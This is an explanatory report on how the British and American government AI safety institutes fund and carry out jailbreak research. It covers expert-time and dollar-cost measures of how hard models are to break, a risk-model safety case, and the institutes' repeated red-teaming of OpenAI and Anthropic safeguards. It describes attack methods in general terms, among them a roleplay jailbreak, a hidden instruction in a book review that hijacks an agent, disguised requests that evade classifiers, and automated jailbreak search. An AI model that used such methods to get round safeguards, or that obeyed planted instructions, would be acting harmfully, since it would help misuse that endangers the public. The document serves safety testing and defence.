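# Government AI safety institutes as funders and producers of jailbreak research

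## What are the government AI safety institutes, and why do they study jailbreaks?

The government AI safety institutes are public research bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangers to the public and to national security. Britain and the United States each launched one in November 2023. By May 2026, according to the New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies. In much of the testing, staff ask a model questions about biology or computer security and grade the answers. In some tests, they try to make a model give help that its developer has trained it to refuse, and then tell the developer what they found. The British institute also pays outside researchers to work on these problems.

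### The terms, with one example

Suppose a publisher runs a book-club chatbot on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from a large amount of text. The publisher has trained the chatbot never to reveal how a mystery novel ends. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a scene in which the butler tells an old friend everything, and the dialogue includes the murderer's name. The second request is a **jailbreak**, an input that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to make it refuse.

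Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A **universal jailbreak** works across a wide range of forbidden requests on a given model. Testers care most about these because anyone planning serious harm needs answers to many questions and would otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each.

**Safeguards** are the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse, which is harm a person does by using a model, as opposed to harm from the model's own conduct. The publisher can train the chatbot to refuse, run a second program (a monitoring classifier) that scans questions and replies for spoilers, and ban readers who keep trying to get them. Inviting a few readers to get past these safeguards and report back is **red-teaming**, which means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

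An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as browsing the web or placing orders. In **agent hijacking**, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. For example, if a chatbot can read online reviews and buy books for its users, someone could post a review with a hidden instruction to add a certain title to every order. If the chatbot obeys, the user pays for a book they didn't ask for. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

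An **open-weight model** is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's replies. Someone who downloads them could train away the model's refusals, and the publisher could not monitor or ban that person. Safeguards on such a model offer little protection against a capable person, so it is more useful for testers to measure what the model can do without them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and the American centre tested it soon afterwards.

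### From a taskforce to the UK institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then the leading AI developers. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining, became the taskforce's chair in June. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, only one AI researcher worked for the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

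In November 2023 Sunak's government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. At the summit the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body within DSIT, the AI Safety Institute. The ministerial foreword to DSIT's policy paper to Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), compared the release of ChatGPT to the shock of Sputnik.

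The new body was set up to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive AI safety research inside and outside the institute, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Its evaluations were meant to cover safeguards from the start. It grew quickly for a government office, from two dozen researchers in February 2024 to more than 30 by May, when it also announced an office in San Francisco. By its first anniversary, in November 2024, it had evaluated 16 models, according to its director and its chief technology officer (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*).

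On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Ministers presented the change as a sharper focus on national security and crime. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to its GOV.UK page, although its own website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The move was probably part of the reorganisation of departments that the government announced in July 2026.

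### The American centre inside NIST

The Biden administration announced its own institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and two days after the President signed a broad executive order on AI. It placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly adopt NIST's guidance because they find it useful or their customers expect it, not because NIST enforces it, and the new institute worked the same way.

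In April 2024, the ministers responsible for the two institutes, Michelle Donelan for Britain and Gina Raimondo for the United States, signed an agreement to coordinate the institutes' testing, standards and research. The institutes then ran joint exercises, including tests of models before release.

The American body has since changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

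The centre's latest name follows a change of vocabulary across the federal government. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026), published on 30 September, reported President Trump's plan to rename artificial intelligence officially. By the end of that day, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI as *Super intelligence*. Some time between then and 8 November, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact date is unclear, but the Associated Press used the new name on 8 November and added that the centre had gone by the old one until recently. The new name does not mean that the centre has judged the models it tests to be superhuman. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

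### Why a state body attacks models

An official can learn little about a model's safety from seeing it refuse to help with a weapon, because the people a government worries about will not stop at the first refusal. The official needs to know how much skill and time it takes to get past the safeguards, and finding out requires having skilled people try.

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK institute worked with the London firm Faculty AI to test the safeguards on 2023 models. In its first published findings, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that users with basic techniques broke through safeguards immediately. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people, and for some harmful requests the safeguards did not trigger at all. Tests of publicly available models in April 2024 gave similar results. Developers have since put far more work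 into their defences, but attackers have continued to get past them. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The institute measures models' knowledge as well as their resistance to jailbreaks, because a weak safeguard exposes more when the model behind it is more capable. Language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Capabilities have continued to grow since then, including on practical tasks. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could work through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

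Academics also find jailbreaks, often on small budgets, and developers employ their own red teams. The case for governments doing this work too rests partly on independence. A company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result, and Sunak argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Academics don't have that conflict of interest, but they usually get access to a model only when the public does.

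Governments also have secret knowledge that this work needs. Whether an answer would really help somebody build a chemical weapon depends on which steps real weapon-makers fail at, and the people who know that mostly work for governments and cannot publish it. Without their help, a developer may block a harmless textbook fact and let through a detail that a weapons inspector would recognise as the one a weapon-maker needs. The British institute was set up to have such people close at hand. Its staff include former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers, and its advisory board in 2024 included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

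The argument from secrets applies less neatly to the American centre. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It gets classified expertise from other parts of the government, since it is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Its remit also includes looking for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence in the AI systems of rival countries, a task that the British institute does not advertise.

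A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers did not find one in the time they had. The UK institute has acknowledged this limit since its early months, when it wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and Ilott and Leung repeated that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

### Money and staff

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). British figures match that ratio. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the UK institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that, enough to maintain its current operations. At the exchange rate the New York Times used in May 2026, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the American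 sum. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

In the same May article, the New York Times gave a larger figure, describing the UK institute as backed by £360 million of government money, without a breakdown or a span of years. The DSIT allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 add up to £306 million, so £360 million makes sense as a total from the institute's early days to the end of the decade, rather than as an annual budget. If so, the institute had yet to spend roughly two-thirds of it when the article appeared.

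On 24 October 2026 the British finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for the institute, twice the planned allocation for a whole year (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The one-eighth ratio reflects the older plan, so the gap between the two bodies looks set to widen. The funding figures also leave out the UK institute's priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

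Staff numbers are harder to compare. The New York Times put the UK's AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the institute now lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Pay below its senior leaders reaches £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but a fraction of what the same people could earn at an AI company. The Associated Press called the American centre "tiny" without giving a headcount, and the centre had no permanent director in November 2026.

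### Testing by consent

Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. The UK institute described itself in 2024 as a "secondary check" and "not a regulator", and left release decisions, and responsibility for them, to the developers. The American centre relies on voluntary agreements, on terms that date from the Biden years, when the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration has kept that approach. In September 2026 the President asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

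Consent matters most for **pre-deployment testing**, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, because only the developer has the model at that stage. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It published findings six days later. Anthropic could have refused this access. The institutes depend much less on developers' consent once a model is public. The UK institute ran its April 2024 tests on models that anyone could use, and the American centre has evaluated models from Z.ai and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

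Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get free work from people with rare expertise, and they hear about a weakness before an attacker finds it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) cites security improvements that both companies made after research by the American centre and the UK institute. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. But a company that disliked the findings could release its model anyway, or decline to take part next time.

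In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the British government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would help give it "the power and independence" that its work required. Eighteen months later, the New York Times still described the institute as having no regulatory power.

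## How does the UK institute measure how hard a model is to jailbreak?

The UK institute's main measure is **expert time to jailbreak**, the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak for a model. In its early tests, the institute instead counted how often an attack worked, which was little help in comparing models because the attacks almost always succeeded.

### The May 2024 test

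On 20 May 2024, AISI (2024) published its first technical account of its testing, which covered five publicly available large language models. It identified the models by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow) instead of by name and sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Most of the testing measured the models' abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and software engineering. One part tested safeguards, and AISI reported those results for every model except Yellow.

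The testers used harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set written by the institute. The private questions covered information that people rarely need for harmless purposes. The testers put each question to the model plainly and then again using an attack. They used one attack per model, simple enough to automate. They adjusted it on a small batch of questions and scored it on a different batch, to check that it worked on new requests.

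The institute graded the replies in two ways. *Compliance* meant that the model answered instead of refusing, as judged by both human experts and a grading program built on a language model. *Correctness* meant that the answers were still right despite the attack, which matters because a garbled recipe is less dangerous than an accurate one. The institute had no answer key for the harmful questions, so it measured correctness on harmless questions about similar subjects, with and without the attack. An attack that spoiled the harmless answers would probably spoil the harmful ones too.

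Most models complied with few of the harmful questions when testers asked them without a jailbreak. The highest compliance rate was 28%, for the Green model on the private question set. When testers used jailbreaks, every model complied with almost every question in both sets at least once in five tries, and the answers were not substantially less correct. AISI concluded that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

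Those figures are for models from early 2024. By the end of 2025, simple jailbreaks for biology requests no longer worked on the best-defended models.

### Why count hours?

If the success rate is near 100% for every model, it can't be used to rank the models or to detect any but very large improvements. The rate also depends on which attack the testers use, so a developer can reduce it to zero by blocking that attack while leaving the model open to a slightly different one. It also leaves out how hard the attack was to find, which largely determines who could use it. AISI had noticed this last gap by May 2024, when its plans included a better measure of how plausible it was that users would find and use a given attack.

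Testers set a high level of success, work until they reach it, and record how many hours it took. The jailbreak must be universal and draw out answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For that comparison, testers can use a **helpful-only model**, a version of a model with its refusals removed. The institute still measures success rates, but uses them to determine when testers have reached the required level.

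Attack time is a flawed measure because it depends on who is attacking, what they already know and how lucky they are. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, used attack time throughout but called it "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

### Five steps for developers

In February 2025 the institute published advice on how developers should test their own safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

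1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from becoming users at all, and some keep the other defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are strong enough, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outside bodies should collect some of this evidence or check it.
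4. Plan to test again at regular intervals, because people find new jailbreaks after a model's release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show the reasoning to outsiders, with a redacted version for the public if possible.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether seven hours of expert time is a good result. The institute acknowledged this gap three months later in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it asked which metrics to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk, so that a test result could determine whether to release a model.

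### From hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which came with that post, offers one answer. It works through a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper was a collaboration between the institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

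The main claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above some threshold, T. The authors leave T open, along with the kind of harm, which could be deaths or financial damage per year. Three further claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The safeguards, together with the developer's procedures for responding to new attacks, keep the risk on that route below T.
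- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

Much of the evidence is expert judgement, but the middle claim also rests on red-teaming. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and each red-teamer tries to get as many answered as possible. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer. Each red-teamer's work produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

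If the developer banned its red-teamers' accounts, they would spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks. So the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A different team works out the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. If they are better at it than a novice, they will need fewer hours than a novice would, so the final estimate of risk will be too high.

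Next comes what the authors call an uplift model, which converts those hours into expected harm. Suppose people make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*. Let *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and let *p*(*t*) be the chance of success for someone who has worked for time *t*. The expected harm in a year is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

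The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates *R* twice, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. (The paper prints the wrong *p* in the formula for the world without the assistant, apparently by a slip, since it defines a separate curve for that case.)

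Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker can make use of *Q* answers a day, then *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days from an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for those *r* requests costs a further *E*(*r*) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later:

*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*

In an invented example, attackers cannot succeed without 90 answers and can use three a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unprotected model. Getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, bringing the total to 50. Suppose half of the attackers would give up after 40 days and the other half after 60. All of them would have a chance of succeeding without safeguards, but only the more patient half would with them, so the safeguards halve the risk that the model adds.

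A universal jailbreak changes this calculation, because an attacker who has one no longer has to work around the safeguards for each request. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, risk took three months to rise past the threshold, since attackers still needed time to do the work. A rule requiring the developer to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore take effect in time. The rule depends on spotting the jailbreak, so in their plan the red team keeps searching after the model's release, including on social media and black markets, where real attackers would look.

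The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, though a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic numbers. Red teams can't measure how many people will attempt an attack in a year or how much damage a successful attack would do. But those two numbers cancel out if the developer calculates only the *share* of the assistant's added risk that the safeguards remove, as in the example above. That share still depends on how long attackers persist, which is a matter of expert opinion.

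The method also suits some dangers much better than others. It assumes that an attacker's project takes weeks and needs many answers. An attacker who could do great harm with a few requests, or within a day or two, would finish before a one-month deadline had any effect, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Hacking also offers so many routes to harm that it is hard to write test requests that represent them all.

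### What two years of testing found

AISI published its first broad set of safeguards results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

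The finding that drew the most attention comes from a comparison of two leading models, which AISI does not name, released six months apart. In tests that sought help with biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older model, but more than seven hours to develop the new universal jailbreak needed for the newer one. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection that several companies had added, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks.

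The progress was very uneven. In his talk, Davies gave times for three other comparisons:

- **Kind of request.** One model held out for about five hours against requests for biological misuse and about 10 minutes against other harmful requests.
- **Company.** Recent models from different developers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours.
- **Access.** Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

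How hard a model is to jailbreak varies by type of request, and much of that variation comes from where companies focus their effort. A developer may train an extra monitoring model to catch only questions about dangerous biology. AISI adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without annoying ordinary users. The model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

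Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded. The remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, and AISI saw early evidence for this approach in 2025. In October 2026 it reported that filtering was effective and selective in tests on open-weight protein models, which are more specialised than chatbots, but that further training by someone determined to restore the knowledge might undo it.

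The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks succeeded against them in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the institute. R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The trend was slightly positive but far too weak to rely on.

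A low R² does not prove that money and effort make the difference, and the competition's attacks differ from the long expert sessions behind the biology figures. Davies's times of five hours and 10 minutes are better evidence because both are for the same model. The gap could therefore come from a defence that the developer built for biology, but not from a difference in general capability.

AISI argues that making a model take more hours to jailbreak is useful even if every model can eventually be jailbroken, because it gives governments and others time to prepare. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so somebody will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models delay that moment.

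### How much does "40 times" mean?

AISI's figure of about 40 is the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it covers only two models, one from each date, and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. Davies's other figures show that the result depends heavily on the kind of request, and for another kind the newer model might have shown little or no improvement.

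The two times also measure somewhat different work. The older model took only ten minutes because someone had already invented and published the attack, while the seven hours for the newer model include inventing one. Part of the gap therefore reflects what attackers knew at the time. If the new jailbreak became public and the developer failed to block it, the next attacker would need only minutes. Improvement in the testers' skill would have the opposite effect, making the gap smaller. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. If the testers were better by the time they reached the newer model, its defences had improved by more than the gap indicates.

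The number is based on attacks by experts, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. The number doesn't show how much longer, which is the question that matters most for public safety. AISI also cautions that it measured whether the models complied, which does not show that an answer was accurate or that a novice could have used it.

In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, a novice spends at least two weeks on an attempt. If finding a universal jailbreak took the novice seven hours, as it took the expert, it would add less than a day to a project of weeks or months and deter almost nobody. The safeguards would reduce risk substantially only if novices needed weeks to do what an expert does in a day, or if account bans and quick repairs kept forcing them to start again. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is a real engineering gain, but on its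 own it is weak evidence that a determined amateur would give up.

### Newer evidence, measured in dollars

AISI had listed no second Trends Report by the end of October 2026, so the 2025 figures remain its main public comparison of attack times. Other evidence suggests that defences had spread beyond biology. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that getting hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot took six hours, well above the 10 minutes or so that Davies had given for non-biological requests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures concern different models and perhaps different standards of success. Attack methods also advanced, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

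In an outside test that summer, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out to estimate difficulty in dollars instead, as the cost of breaking each of four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

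The team tried these jailbreaks on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, it tested them in three rounds. A jailbreak had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before the team ran it on the full 72. It counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of those, so "universal" here means across a single domain, such as explosives.

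| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

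The results fit what the UK institute had found a year earlier. Developers differed widely, and biology was again the best-defended subject, even in a weak model. The expert's attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than the older model in the other four domains. FAR.AI's announcement on 29 July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), said the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain tested. The technical report does not support that, because its headline price is for a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The cheapest domain for Grok was cyber, at $24.

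The automated graders probably missed some successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. When Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements on 600 replies, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The team did not check whether the answers were accurate, but cites research suggesting that jailbreaks once made models' answers worse and that this effect disappears as models become more capable. This matches the institute's 2024 finding that correctness barely fell.

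For the two models that withstood the attacks, the test gives only a minimum estimate of their vulnerability. The team left out all attacks that adjust themselves by trial and error against the live model because they cost much more to run, though it expects these attacks to work best against strong defences. The results also date from June and July 2026, and by September OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

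### When hours and dollars disagree

The two measures can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published account of its safety testing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

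FAR.AI tested the public version after OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks that the institute reported, which may explain part of this. A difference in method probably explains the rest. FAR.AI's random search recombines known ideas, so its cost rises steeply once a developer has learned to block all of them. An expert who thinks of a new idea can skip the search. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and at that salary seven hours of work costs roughly £600 in wages, or about $800. A model that costs more than $14,000 to break by random search could therefore cost an expert's employer less than a tenth as much. This estimate leaves out the years the expert spent learning, so the attack would not be cheap for everyone.

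Automation can make the measures diverge in the opposite direction. Once someone has built a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically, an expert might spend 10 minutes starting it and then leave it running at great expense. The model would look almost undefended when measured in expert time, even though most people might be unable to afford the attack. The institute has its own automated technique, so this is a practical concern, and a figure in expert hours would need a computing cost alongside it.

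Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Seven hours and $14,000 would both be trivial for a state or a criminal group with money and skilled staff. The novice in the safety case has less than $30,000, so they might be able to afford $14,000, but it would take about half their money, and FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its tools. Each failed attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. The safety case represents this as extra days, which slow a random search that fails thousands of times much more than an attacker who starts with one attack that works.

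## What happens when an institute tests a company's safeguards?

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test in which they got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model, mostly with publicly known methods. Over the following year they moved from single pre-release tests to months of repeated testing, in which they reported weaknesses, the developer made changes, and they attacked again.

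### Two joint tests in 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

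The first joint report covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. They tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes could get round the built-in safeguards they tested, the US institute in most cases and the UK institute routinely.

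In the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the British team's main attack took little effort. It used a publicly known strategy, and the team had developed it against the previous version of the same model without adapting it to the new one. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from HarmBench on a single try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. The older model had complied with 98.7% on a single try, so the upgrade made the attack less reliable, but five tries on the new model worked almost as often as one on the old. The attack barely changed the model's accuracy on harmless science questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it.

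The British team also used 46 requests for help with crimes, from a private set it had written with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The same attack got the model to comply with 85.3% of these within five tries. For an AI agent built on the model, a simple attack raised the agent's compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The agent's tools were simulated, so it could do no real damage.

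The American team graded how helpful the replies were from 1 to 5. When it made harmful requests directly, 98% of the replies scored 1, meaning a refusal or nothing useful. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The team used a language model as the grader and calibrated it against only 50 hand-graded replies, so the scores are better evidence that the model stopped refusing than that its answers were correct.

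The British team also tried two other public attacks and got contradictory results about whether the upgrade had helped. One worked better on the new model than on the old one (60.7% against 35.7% in five tries), and the other worked much worse (19% against 53% in 20 tries). Anyone who had used only one attack would have drawn a confident conclusion that depended on which one they picked. The American team proposed that later tests account for the time and information needed to construct a jailbreak, which is close to what the UK institute now measures in expert hours.

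The institutes had tested only the defences built into the model, and for a limited time. NIST's summary does not mention any changes Anthropic made in response.

The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the other three domains from the Claude test but not safeguards. It reports that o1 performed largely on a par with earlier models, except in cryptography. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and the difference included three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. Experts from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, helped with the hacking tests.

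The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adds that the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, which may be why they didn't test safeguards. Attacking incomplete defences would have revealed little about the released product. In its launch document for o1, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results.

### Months of testing at OpenAI

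In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers with experience in AI red-teaming and biosecurity looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI sometimes set up special configurations so the testers could pursue new questions raised by the results.

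The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led to different kinds of repair:

- **Changes to the product.** Some configurations let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them.
- **Changes to enforcement.** Some reports exposed faults in how OpenAI had put its own usage policies into practice.
- **Further training.** OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers on the kinds of case they had missed.

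The configuration faults show why testers need access to the whole product. A model can refuse reliably while the software around it lets harmful content through, and someone who tests only the model's replies would miss this. OpenAI singled out end-to-end testing of the product as especially useful.

OpenAI also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated tools, and tested its monitors against them while improving the monitors. A jailbreak can therefore be useful even after the company has fixed it, because the company can use it to check that a later change has not reopened the gap.

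The American centre tested ChatGPT Agent that summer too, but for agent hijacking instead of jailbreaks.

### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic's work with governments in 2025 centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations with a model to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes several successive versions to attack, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testing began before the models' release and continued afterwards. The teams were in touch daily at critical moments.

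The testers found that hidden instructions could mislead early versions of the classifiers and that some ways of disguising a request got past them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection to address the second. The testers also built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account in September 2025.

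One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking the attack, because it concluded that the attack belonged to a class that the safeguards were badly arranged to catch. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the redesign to the severity of the jailbreak, while Anthropic's explanation emphasizes the breadth of the weakness. The distinction matters for judging the repair, because a company can patch a severe but isolated fault in a day, but patching one attack on a general weakness leaves an attacker free to try the next variation.

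### What the companies let the testers see

Both companies gave the institutes much more than an ordinary account.

| Access | Who gave it | How it helps the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic | They can report weaknesses before the public could exploit them |
| Helpful-only models | OpenAI and Anthropic | They can compare a jailbroken answer with an unrestricted one |
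| Versions with some defences switched off | OpenAI and Anthropic | They can attack one layer at a time |
| Classifier scores | Anthropic | They can see whether a change brought an attack closer to success |
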